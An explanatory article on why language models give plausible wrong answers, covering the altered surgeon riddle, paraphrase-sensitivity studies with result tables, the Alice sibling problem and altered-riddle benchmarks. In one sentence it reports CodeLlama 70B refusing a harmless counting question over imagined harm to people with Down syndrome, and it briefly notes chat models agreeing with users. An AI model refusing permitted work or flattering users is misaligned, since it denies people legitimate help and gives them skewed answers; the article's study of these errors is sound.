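# Plausible-sounding wrong answers from language models: how frequent response patterns can override correct reasoning

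## What is a plausible-sounding wrong answer, and how does a model come to write one?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its answers are usually fluent and on topic whether they are right or wrong, so readers can't easily spot a wrong one by its style. Some wrong answers come from a lack of knowledge. In other cases, the model gets a question wrong but answers it correctly when it is reworded, or it answers a famous question that only resembles the one the user typed. A common suspicion is that these errors come from the training data, because certain questions appear there repeatedly with the same answer.

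### The surgeon riddle

The standard example is an old riddle. *The Sexist Doctor Riddle*, in the USC Digital Folklore Archives, records a telling from 2012 in which a man and his son crash on an icy road, ambulances take them to different hospitals, and the doctor at the son's hospital refuses to operate because the boy is the doctor's own son. The answer is that the doctor is his mother. The riddle dates from the 1970s and stumps people who picture every surgeon as a man. There are many versions, including one in *Decoding Stumpers* (2023), which compares language models with human solvers, where the father dies in the crash.

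The prompt engineer Riley Goodside wrote a version of the riddle in which the answer is in the opening words. It begins "The emphatically male surgeon who is also the boy's father", has this surgeon refuse to operate on his son, and asks how that is possible. In a shared conversation, Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral AI, still replied that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and added that the riddle exposes the assumption that a surgeon must be male.

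In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gave the same prompt to Claude Sonnet 4, then a new model from Anthropic, and got a different wrong answer: the boy must have two fathers. In the full transcript, which he posted under his username simonw (2025), the model wrote that the surgeon could be one father while "the man who died in the crash" was the other. The crash and the death come from the original riddle and do not appear in Goodside's prompt.

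Models also make this error outside brain-teasers. According to a July 2025 release from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system, Shelly Soffer and colleagues gave several commercial models well-known medical ethics cases with one fact changed. In the original version of one case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child. The researchers rewrote it so that the parents had already consented, and many models still recommended overriding the refusal. They also tried an altered surgeon riddle that named the father as the surgeon, and some models answered "mother".

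### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text. The text added after the prompt is called the continuation. No separate step compares the answer with the facts in the prompt, so any such comparison has to happen within the computation of the scores.

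Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the opening of an answer can strongly affect the rest. Le Chat's reply began by calling the prompt a classic riddle about stereotypes. That opening presumably made "the boy's mother" a much more likely ending than if the reply had begun by repeating who the surgeon was.

Researchers call the choice of the next token decoding, and there are two usual methods. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called the temperature, T. The software divides every token's score by T, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / T). At T = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. Below 1, likely tokens become more likely and unlikely ones less likely, and as T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

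Sampling makes wrong answers harder to study, because a model can answer the same question correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measured how much of the variation comes from sampling. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, two samples of the same wording from the small model Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time at a temperature of 0.7. Between two different wordings of the same question, correctness differed 17.2% of the time. Even with greedy decoding, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases.

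Log-odds make it easier to compare two answers. The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities, so zero means they are equally probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the original riddle a model gives "mother" 100 times the probability of "father". The log-odds are then 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. If someone edits the riddle to name the father as the surgeon, and the edit multiplies the probability of "father" relative to "mother" by ten, the log-odds fall by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. They are now 2.3, and "mother" is still ten times as probable as "father". Greedy decoding chooses "mother" every time. If these are the only two candidates and each is a single token, sampling at T = 1 produces "father" about once in eleven tries. At T = 0.5 the log-odds double to 4.6, and "father" appears about once in a hundred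 tries.

In this example, the edit moved the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough. So a wrong answer alone does not prove that the edit had no effect on the model's computation.

The scores result from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it predicts the next token well across a very large body of writing. If a riddle appears thousands of times in that writing, nearly always followed by the same solution, training shifts the parameters toward that solution thousands of times. In post-training, developers train the model further on example conversations and on judgments of its replies, until it behaves like an assistant instead of just continuing a document. Post-training changes the patterns learned in pretraining but doesn't reliably erase them.

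Reasoning models get additional post-training that rewards them for writing out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps are tokens like any others, so a model can use them to write down that the surgeon is the father, but it can also use them to work through the wrong puzzle at length. On balance, the steps seem to help. In January 2025, the GitHub user cpldcpu noted in *Misguided Attention* (2024), a growing collection of altered puzzles, that models had kept improving on them, especially after OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning models.

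### Two failures that look alike

People often file two quite different errors under "the model is sensitive to wording".

One kind is the paraphrase failure, in which a model's answer changes when a question is reworded, even though the meaning and the correct answer stay the same. For example, a model might answer 1934 to "In what year did Marie Curie die?" but 1943 to "Marie Curie's death came in which year?" The correct answer to both is 1934. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, write the requirement as f(x) = f(T(x)), where f is the model, x is the question and T is a rewording that preserves meaning. The hard part in practice is making sure that T preserves meaning. They had one model write the paraphrases and ran two automatic checks on each. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and judged that 92% to 98% of them asked exactly the same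 thing.

The altered-problem failure runs the other way. Someone makes a small edit that changes the correct answer, and the model's answer stays where it was. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, built thirty pairs of this sort. One of them goes roughly as follows:

- Six eggs are in a basket and six people take one egg each. How can one egg still be in the basket? (The last person took the basket with the egg in it.)
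- Six eggs are in a basket and five people take one egg each. How can one egg still be in the basket? (Six minus five is one.)

Nine models, all running without their step-by-step reasoning modes, got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The altered riddles are unlikely to be harder or badly written, since a hundred human participants scored 50.5% on the genuine riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones, which were easier for anyone who read them literally.

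*Misguided Attention* has many more examples, some so absurd that the right answer clearly takes little reasoning. In one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead, and the reader must decide whether to divert it onto one living person. In another, a dead cat goes into Schrödinger's box, and the reader must say how likely it is to be alive a day later.

Testing a model on paraphrased questions reveals little about how it handles altered problems, and vice versa. A program that returned the same stored answer to every prompt resembling a known question would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases but would fail every altered problem. A program that reacted strongly to each changed word might solve the altered problems but answer paraphrases inconsistently. So a model's consistency under rewording is not, by itself, evidence that its answers follow the meaning of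 the question.

A similar type of problem to the altered one leaves the decisive fact unstated. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash may recommend walking, because that is the usual advice for short distances, even though the car has to get there too.

### Ruling out ignorance

A model that never learned when Marie Curie died will also fluently produce a year, probably the wrong one. This error has a different cause from the other two failures and needs a different remedy, so a test has to distinguish it from them.

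The simplest way to check whether a model knows a fact is to ask for it on its own, in plain words and in a new conversation. If the model answers correctly, it has the fact, and something about the other wording caused the error. Researchers run this check at scale in two ways. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a project that trains a model to write paraphrases likely to expose errors, counts a failure only when the tested model had answered the original wording correctly. Even GPT-5 got some of these paraphrases wrong. Faghih and colleagues also treat a right answer to at least one wording as a sign that the model has the knowledge, even when it got the original wording wrong.

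That criterion is generous, especially for yes-or-no questions, where a model that guessed at random on each of eight wordings would be right at least once 99.6% of the time. Luck matters much less on an open question about a date or a name, though a model that switches between two candidate years could still sometimes give the right one by chance. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, different wordings produced more disagreement than repeated sampling in eleven of twelve settings. The exception was a small model that answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so it had almost no right answers to lose.

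An altered problem usually states the needed fact in the prompt, so the model can't be going wrong because it doesn't know that fact. It might instead be unable to draw the conclusion. In Willison's transcript, he responded to the wrong answer by asking why the surgeon could not just be the boy's dad. The model agreed at once and explained sensibly why a surgeon might decline to operate on his own child. This is only weak evidence that the model could reach the correct reading, because the follow-up question contains the answer and chat models tend to agree with their users. A better test would ask the model, in a new conversation and without the riddle's phrasing, whether a surgeon can be his patient's father and why he might refuse to operate.

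### When is the frequent answer the cause?

The frequent answer is the one that appears most often with similar prompts in the training text, whether or not it is correct for the current prompt. For prompts that resemble the surgeon riddle, it is "the boy's mother". *Misguided Attention* gives the usual explanation, that models mistake an altered problem for the original because the original occurs so often in their training data. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* similarly says that the model matches the puzzle to its more common variant and misses the edit.

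Claude Sonnet 4's reply does not quite fit that account. The model wrote that this version specifies a male surgeon, so it had not missed the edit, and the answer it settled on, two fathers, was not the usual one. Perhaps it had learned from its training data to give clever solutions to prompts that look like riddles, rather than to repeat a particular answer. Fascendini and colleagues found this pattern often, as 90.8% of the errors on their altered riddles applied a trick or a non-literal reading where the plain one would do. Anthropic had evidently met the problem before, since it instructed an earlier model, Claude 3.7, to quote every premise of a classic puzzle word for word before solving it, in case the puzzle was a new variant. Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same instruction, and it still failed.

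If frequent patterns cause these errors, the errors should be more common where the pattern is more frequent. Fascendini and colleagues tested a similar prediction by showing each model the first 40% of an original riddle and measuring how much of the rest it could reproduce. Better recall went with higher accuracy on that riddle and lower accuracy on an altered version of it. With each increase of one standard deviation in recall, the odds of a correct answer were multiplied by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the altered version. This evidence is correlational, and recall is only a stand-in for how often a text appeared in training, but general ability is a poor explanation for accuracy rising on one version and falling on the other.

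The same data also show a limit to the explanation, since a model that has memorised a riddle can evidently still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles nearly word for word, the highest share of any model, but on the altered versions Claude Opus 4.6 was right 34.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 86.0%.

Several results would be evidence that a frequent answer did not cause a model's errors. The wrong answers might vary widely instead of clustering around the familiar solution. The model might do just as badly on an unfamiliar problem of the same form and difficulty, or keep failing after researchers remove the phrases that recall the famous version of the problem. The strongest test would be to change how often an answer appears in the training data and measure whether the error rate changes too. A wrong answer's confident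 tone is not evidence either way, since a model can write a correct answer in the same tone.

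## How often does rephrasing a question change whether the answer is correct?

Because a paraphrase doesn't change the correct answer, researchers can reword each question, grade all the answers against the same key, and count how often the grade changes. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, the grade switches between correct and not correct on about 3% to 9% of questions, depending on the benchmark. For the smallest models, the figure can exceed 20%. Overall accuracy usually changes much less, because the answers that become correct largely offset those that stop being correct.

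Faghih and colleagues report that Elazar and colleagues tested language models in 2021 on ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased factual queries, and found that the models often gave inconsistent answers to different wordings of the same query.

### How the main experiment worked

Faghih and colleagues randomly sampled questions from four benchmarks. SimpleQA (1,129 questions) tests knowledge of single facts and is hard even for large models. TruthfulQA (511) covers common misconceptions, GSM8K (989) consists of grade-school word problems, and MATH-500 (152) contains harder mathematics. The 13 models ranged from Qwen-3 0.6B (0.6 billion parameters) to GPT-4.1.

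GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each request included a hint to change the structure, such as by reordering the clauses, or to use a certain tone, such as formal or casual. The researchers threw out any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since it would test very little. They kept the rest only if GPT-4.1-mini rated the two questions interchangeable and a smaller model, trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another, classified each question as implying the other. On GSM8K, about eight paraphrases per question remained. Human annotators' approval rates were 98.0% on TruthfulQA, 96.9% on SimpleQA, 94.6% on MATH-500 and 92.4% on GSM8K.

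All models answered with deterministic decoding, so random sampling can't explain the differences between wordings. For the math questions, software treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. For the factual questions, four language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and a grade counted only if at least three of them agreed. This is presumably why the number of scored questions differs between the tested models.

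### Accuracy can stay still while answers change

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in their original wording. Researchers then ask it several paraphrases of each question and count the question as right if most of the answers are right. Nine questions the model originally got right now count as wrong, and nine it got wrong now count as right. Accuracy is still 60%, but the result has changed on 18 questions.

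The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the grade of the original answer differs from the most common grade across paraphrases. Here it is 18%, or 18 of 100 questions. Flip rates measure changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately. Of the 60 questions the model first got right, 9 (15%) were most often graded wrong when paraphrased, and of the 40 it first got wrong, 9 (22.5%) were most often graded right.

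Rephrasing can change which questions a model answers correctly while barely changing its overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA with the original wordings and 38.4% by majority vote across paraphrases, but 45 of its answers changed from right to wrong and 46 from wrong to right. For Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, 22 answers changed in each direction, so its accuracy stayed the same.

The table gives both models on all four benchmarks. The counts follow from the flip rates and question totals that Faghih and colleagues published.

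| Model and benchmark | Questions scored | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Correctness flips | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 1,040 | 45 | 46 | 8.8% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 405 | 18 | 13 | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 970 | 17 | 13 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 | 143 | 6 | 1 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1,026 | 8 | 3 | 1.1% | 21.8% |
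| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 385 | 22 | 22 | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, GSM8K | 947 | 62 | 46 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, MATH-500 | 135 | 11 | 5 | 11.9% | 11.9% |

The last two columns agree on the mathematics benchmarks, where an answer is either right or wrong. They differ on the factual benchmarks, which have a third grade, "not attempted". If a model answers the original question incorrectly and declines to answer most of the paraphrases, that counts as a mismatch, even though the model never had the right answer. The most extreme case is Qwen-3 1.7B on SimpleQA, which got only 11 of the 1,026 original questions right, so nearly all of its 21.8% mismatch rate comes from switching between wrong answers and refusals.

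This matters for the study's headline mismatch rate of "more than 23%". The highest value, 23.26%, consists of correctness flips, but it comes from the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on 129 questions from MATH-500. The next highest, 23.12%, is the TruthfulQA result in the table, and only about half of it consists of flips. Neither figure is strong evidence of how often a large model switches between right and wrong answers.

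When a model no longer answers a factual benchmark question correctly after rephrasing, it may have declined to answer rather than given a false answer. GPT-4o lost 31.9% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, but its share of incorrect answers also fell, from 24.4% on the original wordings to an average of 19.1% on the paraphrases. The share of questions it did not attempt rose from 55.8% to 63.6%, so many of the lost answers had probably turned into some form of "I don't know".

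Checking only whether answers are correct also misses cases where rephrasing changes one wrong answer to another. If the correct answer is 14 and a model answers 12 to one wording and 15 to another, it counts as stable because both answers are wrong. On GSM8K, Qwen-3 0.6B's answers to two randomly chosen wordings of a question differed in correctness 23% of the time, but the numbers themselves differed 42% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 8% and 10%, so this mostly affects small models.

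### Disagreement grows with the number of paraphrases

The disagreement rate is the share of questions for which the answers to all the wordings don't get the same grade. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, Faghih and colleagues found a disagreement rate of 15.05%, about five times the mismatch rate of 3.09%. If one answer among eight or nine wordings is graded differently from the rest, the question counts as a disagreement, but the most common grade will not change.

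The disagreement rate therefore depends on how many paraphrases the researchers use. If each paraphrase had an independent chance q of drawing a different grade from the original, the disagreement rate with k paraphrases would be 1 − (1 − q)^k. With q at 2%, the rate would be 9.6% for five paraphrases, 14.9% for eight and 33.2% for twenty. Real paraphrases are not independent, because some questions are much more sensitive to rephrasing than others, but adding a paraphrase still can't lower the rate. Comparing disagreement rates from two studies makes little sense unless they used similar numbers of paraphrases.

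Accuracy can be scored strictly, counting a question only if the model gets every wording right, or loosely, counting it if the model gets at least one right. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on the original wordings of SimpleQA, 25.0% on the strict count and 49.2% on the loose one. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures were 76.3%, 58.5% and 85.7%. Because the loose scores were higher than the original ones, Faghih and colleagues tried having models reword questions themselves before answering.

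The published tables for GSM8K conflict. One gives GPT-4.1's accuracy on the strict count as 70.0% and another as 87.2%. The higher figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. GPT-4.1 got at least one wording right on 96.5% of questions, so a strict count of 87.2% would leave 9.3% with mixed results. But two random wordings differed in correctness 8% of the time on average, and a question with mixed results can contribute at most one half to that average, so at least 15% of the questions must have had mixed results. A strict count of 70.0% would mean that 26.5% had mixed results, which is possible but well above the 15.05% reported elsewhere. The true rate is probably between 15.05% and 26.5%.

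### Larger models and written-out reasoning

Larger models are more consistent on mathematics. When Qwen-3 models answered without written-out reasoning, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 17.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 11.4% at 1.7 billion, 5.7% at 4 billion and 3.3% at 14 billion, then rose slightly to 4.1% at 32 billion.

Qwen-3 models can run with or without reasoning, so Faghih and colleagues tested each one both ways. Reasoning cut the 8-billion-parameter model's mismatch rate from 4.8% to 2.8% on GSM8K, from 8.4% to 2.2% on MATH-500 and from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA. Even with reasoning on, that model answered all 137 scored MATH-500 questions correctly in their original wording but got three of them wrong on most of the paraphrases.

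On SimpleQA, by contrast, reasoning raised the mismatch rate for the 8-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, in the last case from 15.0% to 20.5%. The largest model's correctness flips stayed at about 2% with or without reasoning, so its extra mismatches were moves between wrong answers and non-answers. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned, but it seems to make the model less consistent about whether to guess.

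### Multiple-choice tests

The study with the most models is *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). It took about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each, and tested 34 models on all of them. The four answer options and their order stayed fixed.

On average, models chose at least two different options across different wordings of the same question for 15% to 30% of questions. This disagreement rate compares the options chosen rather than whether they were correct, so it includes switches from one wrong option to another. For 2% to 6% of questions, models chose three or four different options. Most models also scored lower on paraphrases than on the original wordings. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five stayed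 about the same and one improved. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so a leaderboard can be a fair guide to which model is better while overstating how good each one is.

Lunardi and colleagues also found that among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tend to be more accurate, but among smaller models they tend to be less accurate. They could not fully explain this, but their accuracy table suggests a reason. Six models at the bottom have almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%, which is about what guessing would produce with four options. Each of them most likely returned the same option number whatever the question was, which would make its answers perfectly consistent without any understanding of the questions.

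In a smaller experiment, Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions with an easy and a challenging part. The experiment used about 300 questions from each part, with one paraphrase per question. Each model answered paraphrases written by the other, so that neither benefited from its own style. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases than on the original questions. It fell most for Mistral's model on the easy questions, from 84% to 74%.

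These drops are larger than most of the changes in average accuracy that Faghih and colleagues measured, which were typically between 0 and 5 points. One possible reason is that the models had seen the benchmark questions during training and did better on the wording they had seen. Lunardi and colleagues suggest this too. They found that older benchmarks, which have had longer to leak into training data, tended to show more models doing worse on paraphrases, though this trend rests on six benchmarks and was not statistically significant. Another possible reason is that their paraphrases were worse.

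### How much of this is bad scoring or bad paraphrasing?

Some researchers doubt that models are very sensitive to wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the sensitivity in earlier work came from rigid scoring. Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, ignoring what it would write, or by searching its reply for an exact string. Either method can mark a good answer wrong because the model phrased it differently.

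In one study, researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve versions of the instructions that surround each question. Under probability-based scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on the challenging part of ARC ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model read the full answers and judged them, the standard deviation was half a point. For MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a careful program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language-model judge's, so the instability comes from crude matching rather than from automatic scoring in general. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) provides further evidence that probability-based scores depend on wording. Rewording only the correct option and keeping its best-scoring version raised those scores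 by 5 to 9 points.

Scoring is a serious problem for the multiple-choice results. Lunardi and colleagues took the single most probable next token as the answer, so a model could lose the point if that token was "The" instead of a number. They measured Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy on ARC's challenging questions at 66%, whereas Hua and colleagues measured 83% for the same model using a language model as the judge. The samples of questions were not identical, but the 17-point gap suggests that the model lost many points because of the scoring method. Navarro Carranza likewise attributes some errors to requiring models to answer in a fixed format.

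The objection is weaker against Faghih and colleagues, whose models answered freely and whose graders judged meaning. It also doesn't show that individual answers are stable. Hua and colleagues varied only the instructions, not the question, which is a milder test. Their main measure, the spread in overall accuracy, also stays small when gains and losses cancel. They did have people grade a sample of answers, and those grades show more change than the half-point spread suggests. Correctness was the same under all twelve sets of instructions on only 73% of questions, and on 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. So even with careful human grading, about a quarter of the questions had at least one change, although twelve versions give a model many chances to make a mistake.

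The other worry is that a paraphrase may change a question's meaning, so a model that answers the new question correctly will appear to have failed. The studies differ a lot in how well they handle this. Navarro Carranza checked paraphrases by hand and found that some had added or dropped information. The automatic checks in that experiment covered length and formatting but not meaning. Lunardi and colleagues did not check their paraphrases by hand. They argue that the paraphrases must be sound because the number of different answers rose steadily as they added more paraphrases, but that number can't fall, whatever the quality of the paraphrases. Their instructions also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". One of their benchmarks, HellaSwag, asks which of four endings best continues a passage, so a paraphrase that supplied its own ending would have changed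 the task.

Faghih and colleagues had people check paraphrases, which makes it possible to estimate how much drift could lower accuracy. On GSM8K, people rejected 7.6% of the paraphrases they reviewed, and the models' average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points. If most of the faulty paraphrases led to wrong answers, they could account for the whole fall. The fall was also similar in size across models whose original accuracy ranged from 63% to 95%, as one would expect if the same faulty questions caused errors in all of them.

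A stricter filter gives a more direct test. The researchers kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, which raised human approval from 92.4% to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate fell from 3.09% to 1.98% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 2.66% to 1.35%, while Qwen-3 0.6B's rose from 17.70% to 18.78%. Drift therefore seems to have caused a third to a half of the mismatches in the strongest models but hardly any in the weakest. GPT-4.1's remaining mismatch rate is small enough that some of it may be noise, because even greedy decoding can give different answers on repeated runs.

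Drift can't explain the factual results so easily. Human annotators rejected 3.1% of the SimpleQA paraphrases and 2.0% of the TruthfulQA paraphrases. Drift can cause a flip only if roughly half of a question's paraphrases are faulty. Even if the faulty paraphrases were distributed to cause as many flips as possible, they could affect only about 6% of the SimpleQA questions and 4% of the TruthfulQA questions, while GPT-4.1 flipped on 8.8% and 7.7%. Drift probably caused far fewer flips than this worst case allows. Grading errors may also have contributed, since the annotators checked the paraphrases but not the grades, and two of the four graders were small models.

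On current evidence, rewording a factual question changes whether a large model answers it correctly several percent of the time. For grade-school mathematics, the rate is perhaps 1% or 2% and may be lower.

### Newer models

All of these figures come from models at least a year old. No published work appears to measure how often rephrasing a question changes whether models released since mid-2026 answer it correctly. The two closest results concern questions that have no correct answer.

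Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, asked models whether they would first attend to a person or animal in little danger or to an object about to be damaged. They had a separate model reword each of their 285 questions, and kept the 262 rewordings that passed checks by two other models. Rewording changed how often DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 chose the person or animal by only one to three percentage points, and the margins of error for these changes included zero. But these are overall rates, which, like overall accuracy, can stay about the same even when answers to individual questions change.

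*AlienBench* (2026), which scores how novel a model's output is, found much larger effects. Across six wordings of one request, average scores ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5. Wording can matter far more in an open request for something inventive than in a question about a date, so these scores are weak evidence about factual accuracy. If the trend within the Qwen-3 family holds, rephrasing a mathematics question should change whether the answer is correct less often for the newest models than it did for GPT-4.1. There is less reason to expect this improvement for obscure facts.

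## What happens when a familiar problem is altered so that the familiar answer is wrong?

Unlike a paraphrase, an altered problem has a new correct answer, which models often miss. Models that solve nearly all of a set of famous puzzles often solve only 30% to 60% of the altered versions, although at least one recent model does much better. Some tests make a milder change, varying only the numbers and keeping the same method of solution. Models fail many of these too, but the errors look rather different.

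### The sibling problem

In the best-known test of this milder kind, the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has, given that Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. If she has four sisters and one brother, for example, her brother has five sisters. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the problem, and a later version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), added reasoning models.

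The researchers used four sets of numbers, none above seven, and tested each model on each version at least 30 times per prompt type. Of the ordinary language models they tested first, GPT-4o did best, averaging 59% correct answers. Claude 3 Opus averaged 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the others scored below 40%, and several never gave a correct answer.

Accuracy differed greatly between versions of the problem, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never right when she had four sisters and one brother.

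The wrong answers usually come with an explanation. In one example, Claude 3 Opus was asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has four sisters and one brother, and was told to think carefully and double-check its work. It reasoned that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's sisters, concluded that he has as many sisters as she does, and answered four. It said it had checked the reasoning and found no mistakes. The first step is true, but the conclusion leaves out Alice. In another run, with three brothers and three sisters, the same model reached the same point, wrote "But wait!", added Alice to the count and got the right answer.

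Other models' responses contained more invented material. Llama 3 70B's response called the question a "classic lateral thinking puzzle" and concluded that Alice's one sister was Alice herself. CodeLlama 70B's response was a refusal, on the grounds that answering might harm people with Down syndrome, whom the prompt had not mentioned.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models lacked some basic skill by keeping the description of the family and changing the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. Most models answered these correctly nearly every time, including some that had failed the original problem completely. The total number of girls is M + 1, which is also the answer to the original problem. The models could evidently count Alice as a girl and add one, but they often didn't count her as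 her brother's sister.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers added the sentence "Alice is female", which the word "she" already implied, average accuracy rose. Even then, GPT-4o did well only on the two versions in which Alice had more brothers than sisters, and did badly on the two in which she had more sisters than brothers. The order in which the prompt mentioned brothers and sisters can't explain this difference, since each pair included both orders. The relative numbers may matter, but four versions are too few to be sure.

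On the versions that were hard for models, the most common wrong answer was M, the number of sisters stated in the prompt. In the altered surgeon riddle, by contrast, the wrong answer "the boy's mother" comes from outside the prompt. The sibling problem is therefore good evidence that a model can apply a method with some numbers and fail with others, but weaker evidence that a memorised answer overrode the question.

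### When a model has learned the template

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the sibling problem became public, and solved nearly every version of it. It also solved the problem when Bob replaced Alice. But it did much worse on a closely related problem that involved both Alice and Bob and that the researchers had not yet published. They suspect that the original problem had leaked into the model's training data. This is uncertain because a month is a short time for a new problem to enter a model's training.

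A second experiment is more convincing because the researchers controlled the training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B further on examples of the original problem, mixed with ordinary instructions. Its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, and it also did well with Bob in place of Alice. It still did poorly on the problem with both characters, so learning to solve one template had not taught it to handle a very similar family.

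Something like this may explain why an earlier test produced milder results. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned problems from the grade-school benchmark GSM8K into templates and varied the details. Nezhurina and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy varied by only about 7 percentage points across those variations, compared with 67 points on the sibling problem. Llama 3 8B averaged more than 69% on GSM-Symbolic and less than 15% on the sibling problem. Nezhurina and colleagues suggest that GSM8K problems had leaked into the training data. But the models might also have learned to solve this type of problem through ordinary training on similar ones, and the sibling problem requires counting Alice herself, a catch that many school problems lack.

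Reasoning models do better, but not reliably. The researchers tested them on three newer problems to reduce the risk of leakage, including one about male and female friends instead of siblings. Averaged over all three, most reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters got 30% to 60% of answers right, while the largest ordinary models stayed well below 20%. DeepSeek-R1 got 59% on the friends problem but 97% on MATH-500, which contains much harder mathematics. R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 0.3% on the friends problem and 94% on MATH-500.

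Even o3-mini, one of the strongest models in the study, solved one version of a harder problem about colleagues more than 90% of the time but solved another, with only the numbers changed, less than 10% of the time. These reasoning models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current ones would do.

### Riddles without the trick

Altered riddles test more directly whether a model gives a familiar answer instead of the correct one, because the alteration changes the kind of answer required. In one pair from Fascendini and colleagues, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because that is the next day.

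The researchers asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, in separate conversations. The prompt called every question a "word problem", so only the question itself could show that it was a riddle, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the replies, and its grades closely matched those of a person who checked 240 of them.

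The overall averages, 84.9% on the genuine riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, conceal a wide range.

| Model | Genuine riddles | Altered riddles | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 |
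| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 |

Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the models that were best at the genuine riddles tended to have the largest drops on the altered ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a non-literal answer to an estimated 3% of the altered riddles, which contain no trick, compared with 36% to 78% for the other models.

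The researchers originally planned to accept only one answer to each question, but later decided to accept others that made logical sense. For example, a model could say that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday even when he left on Monday. The gap between genuine and altered riddles remained under the original, stricter scoring.

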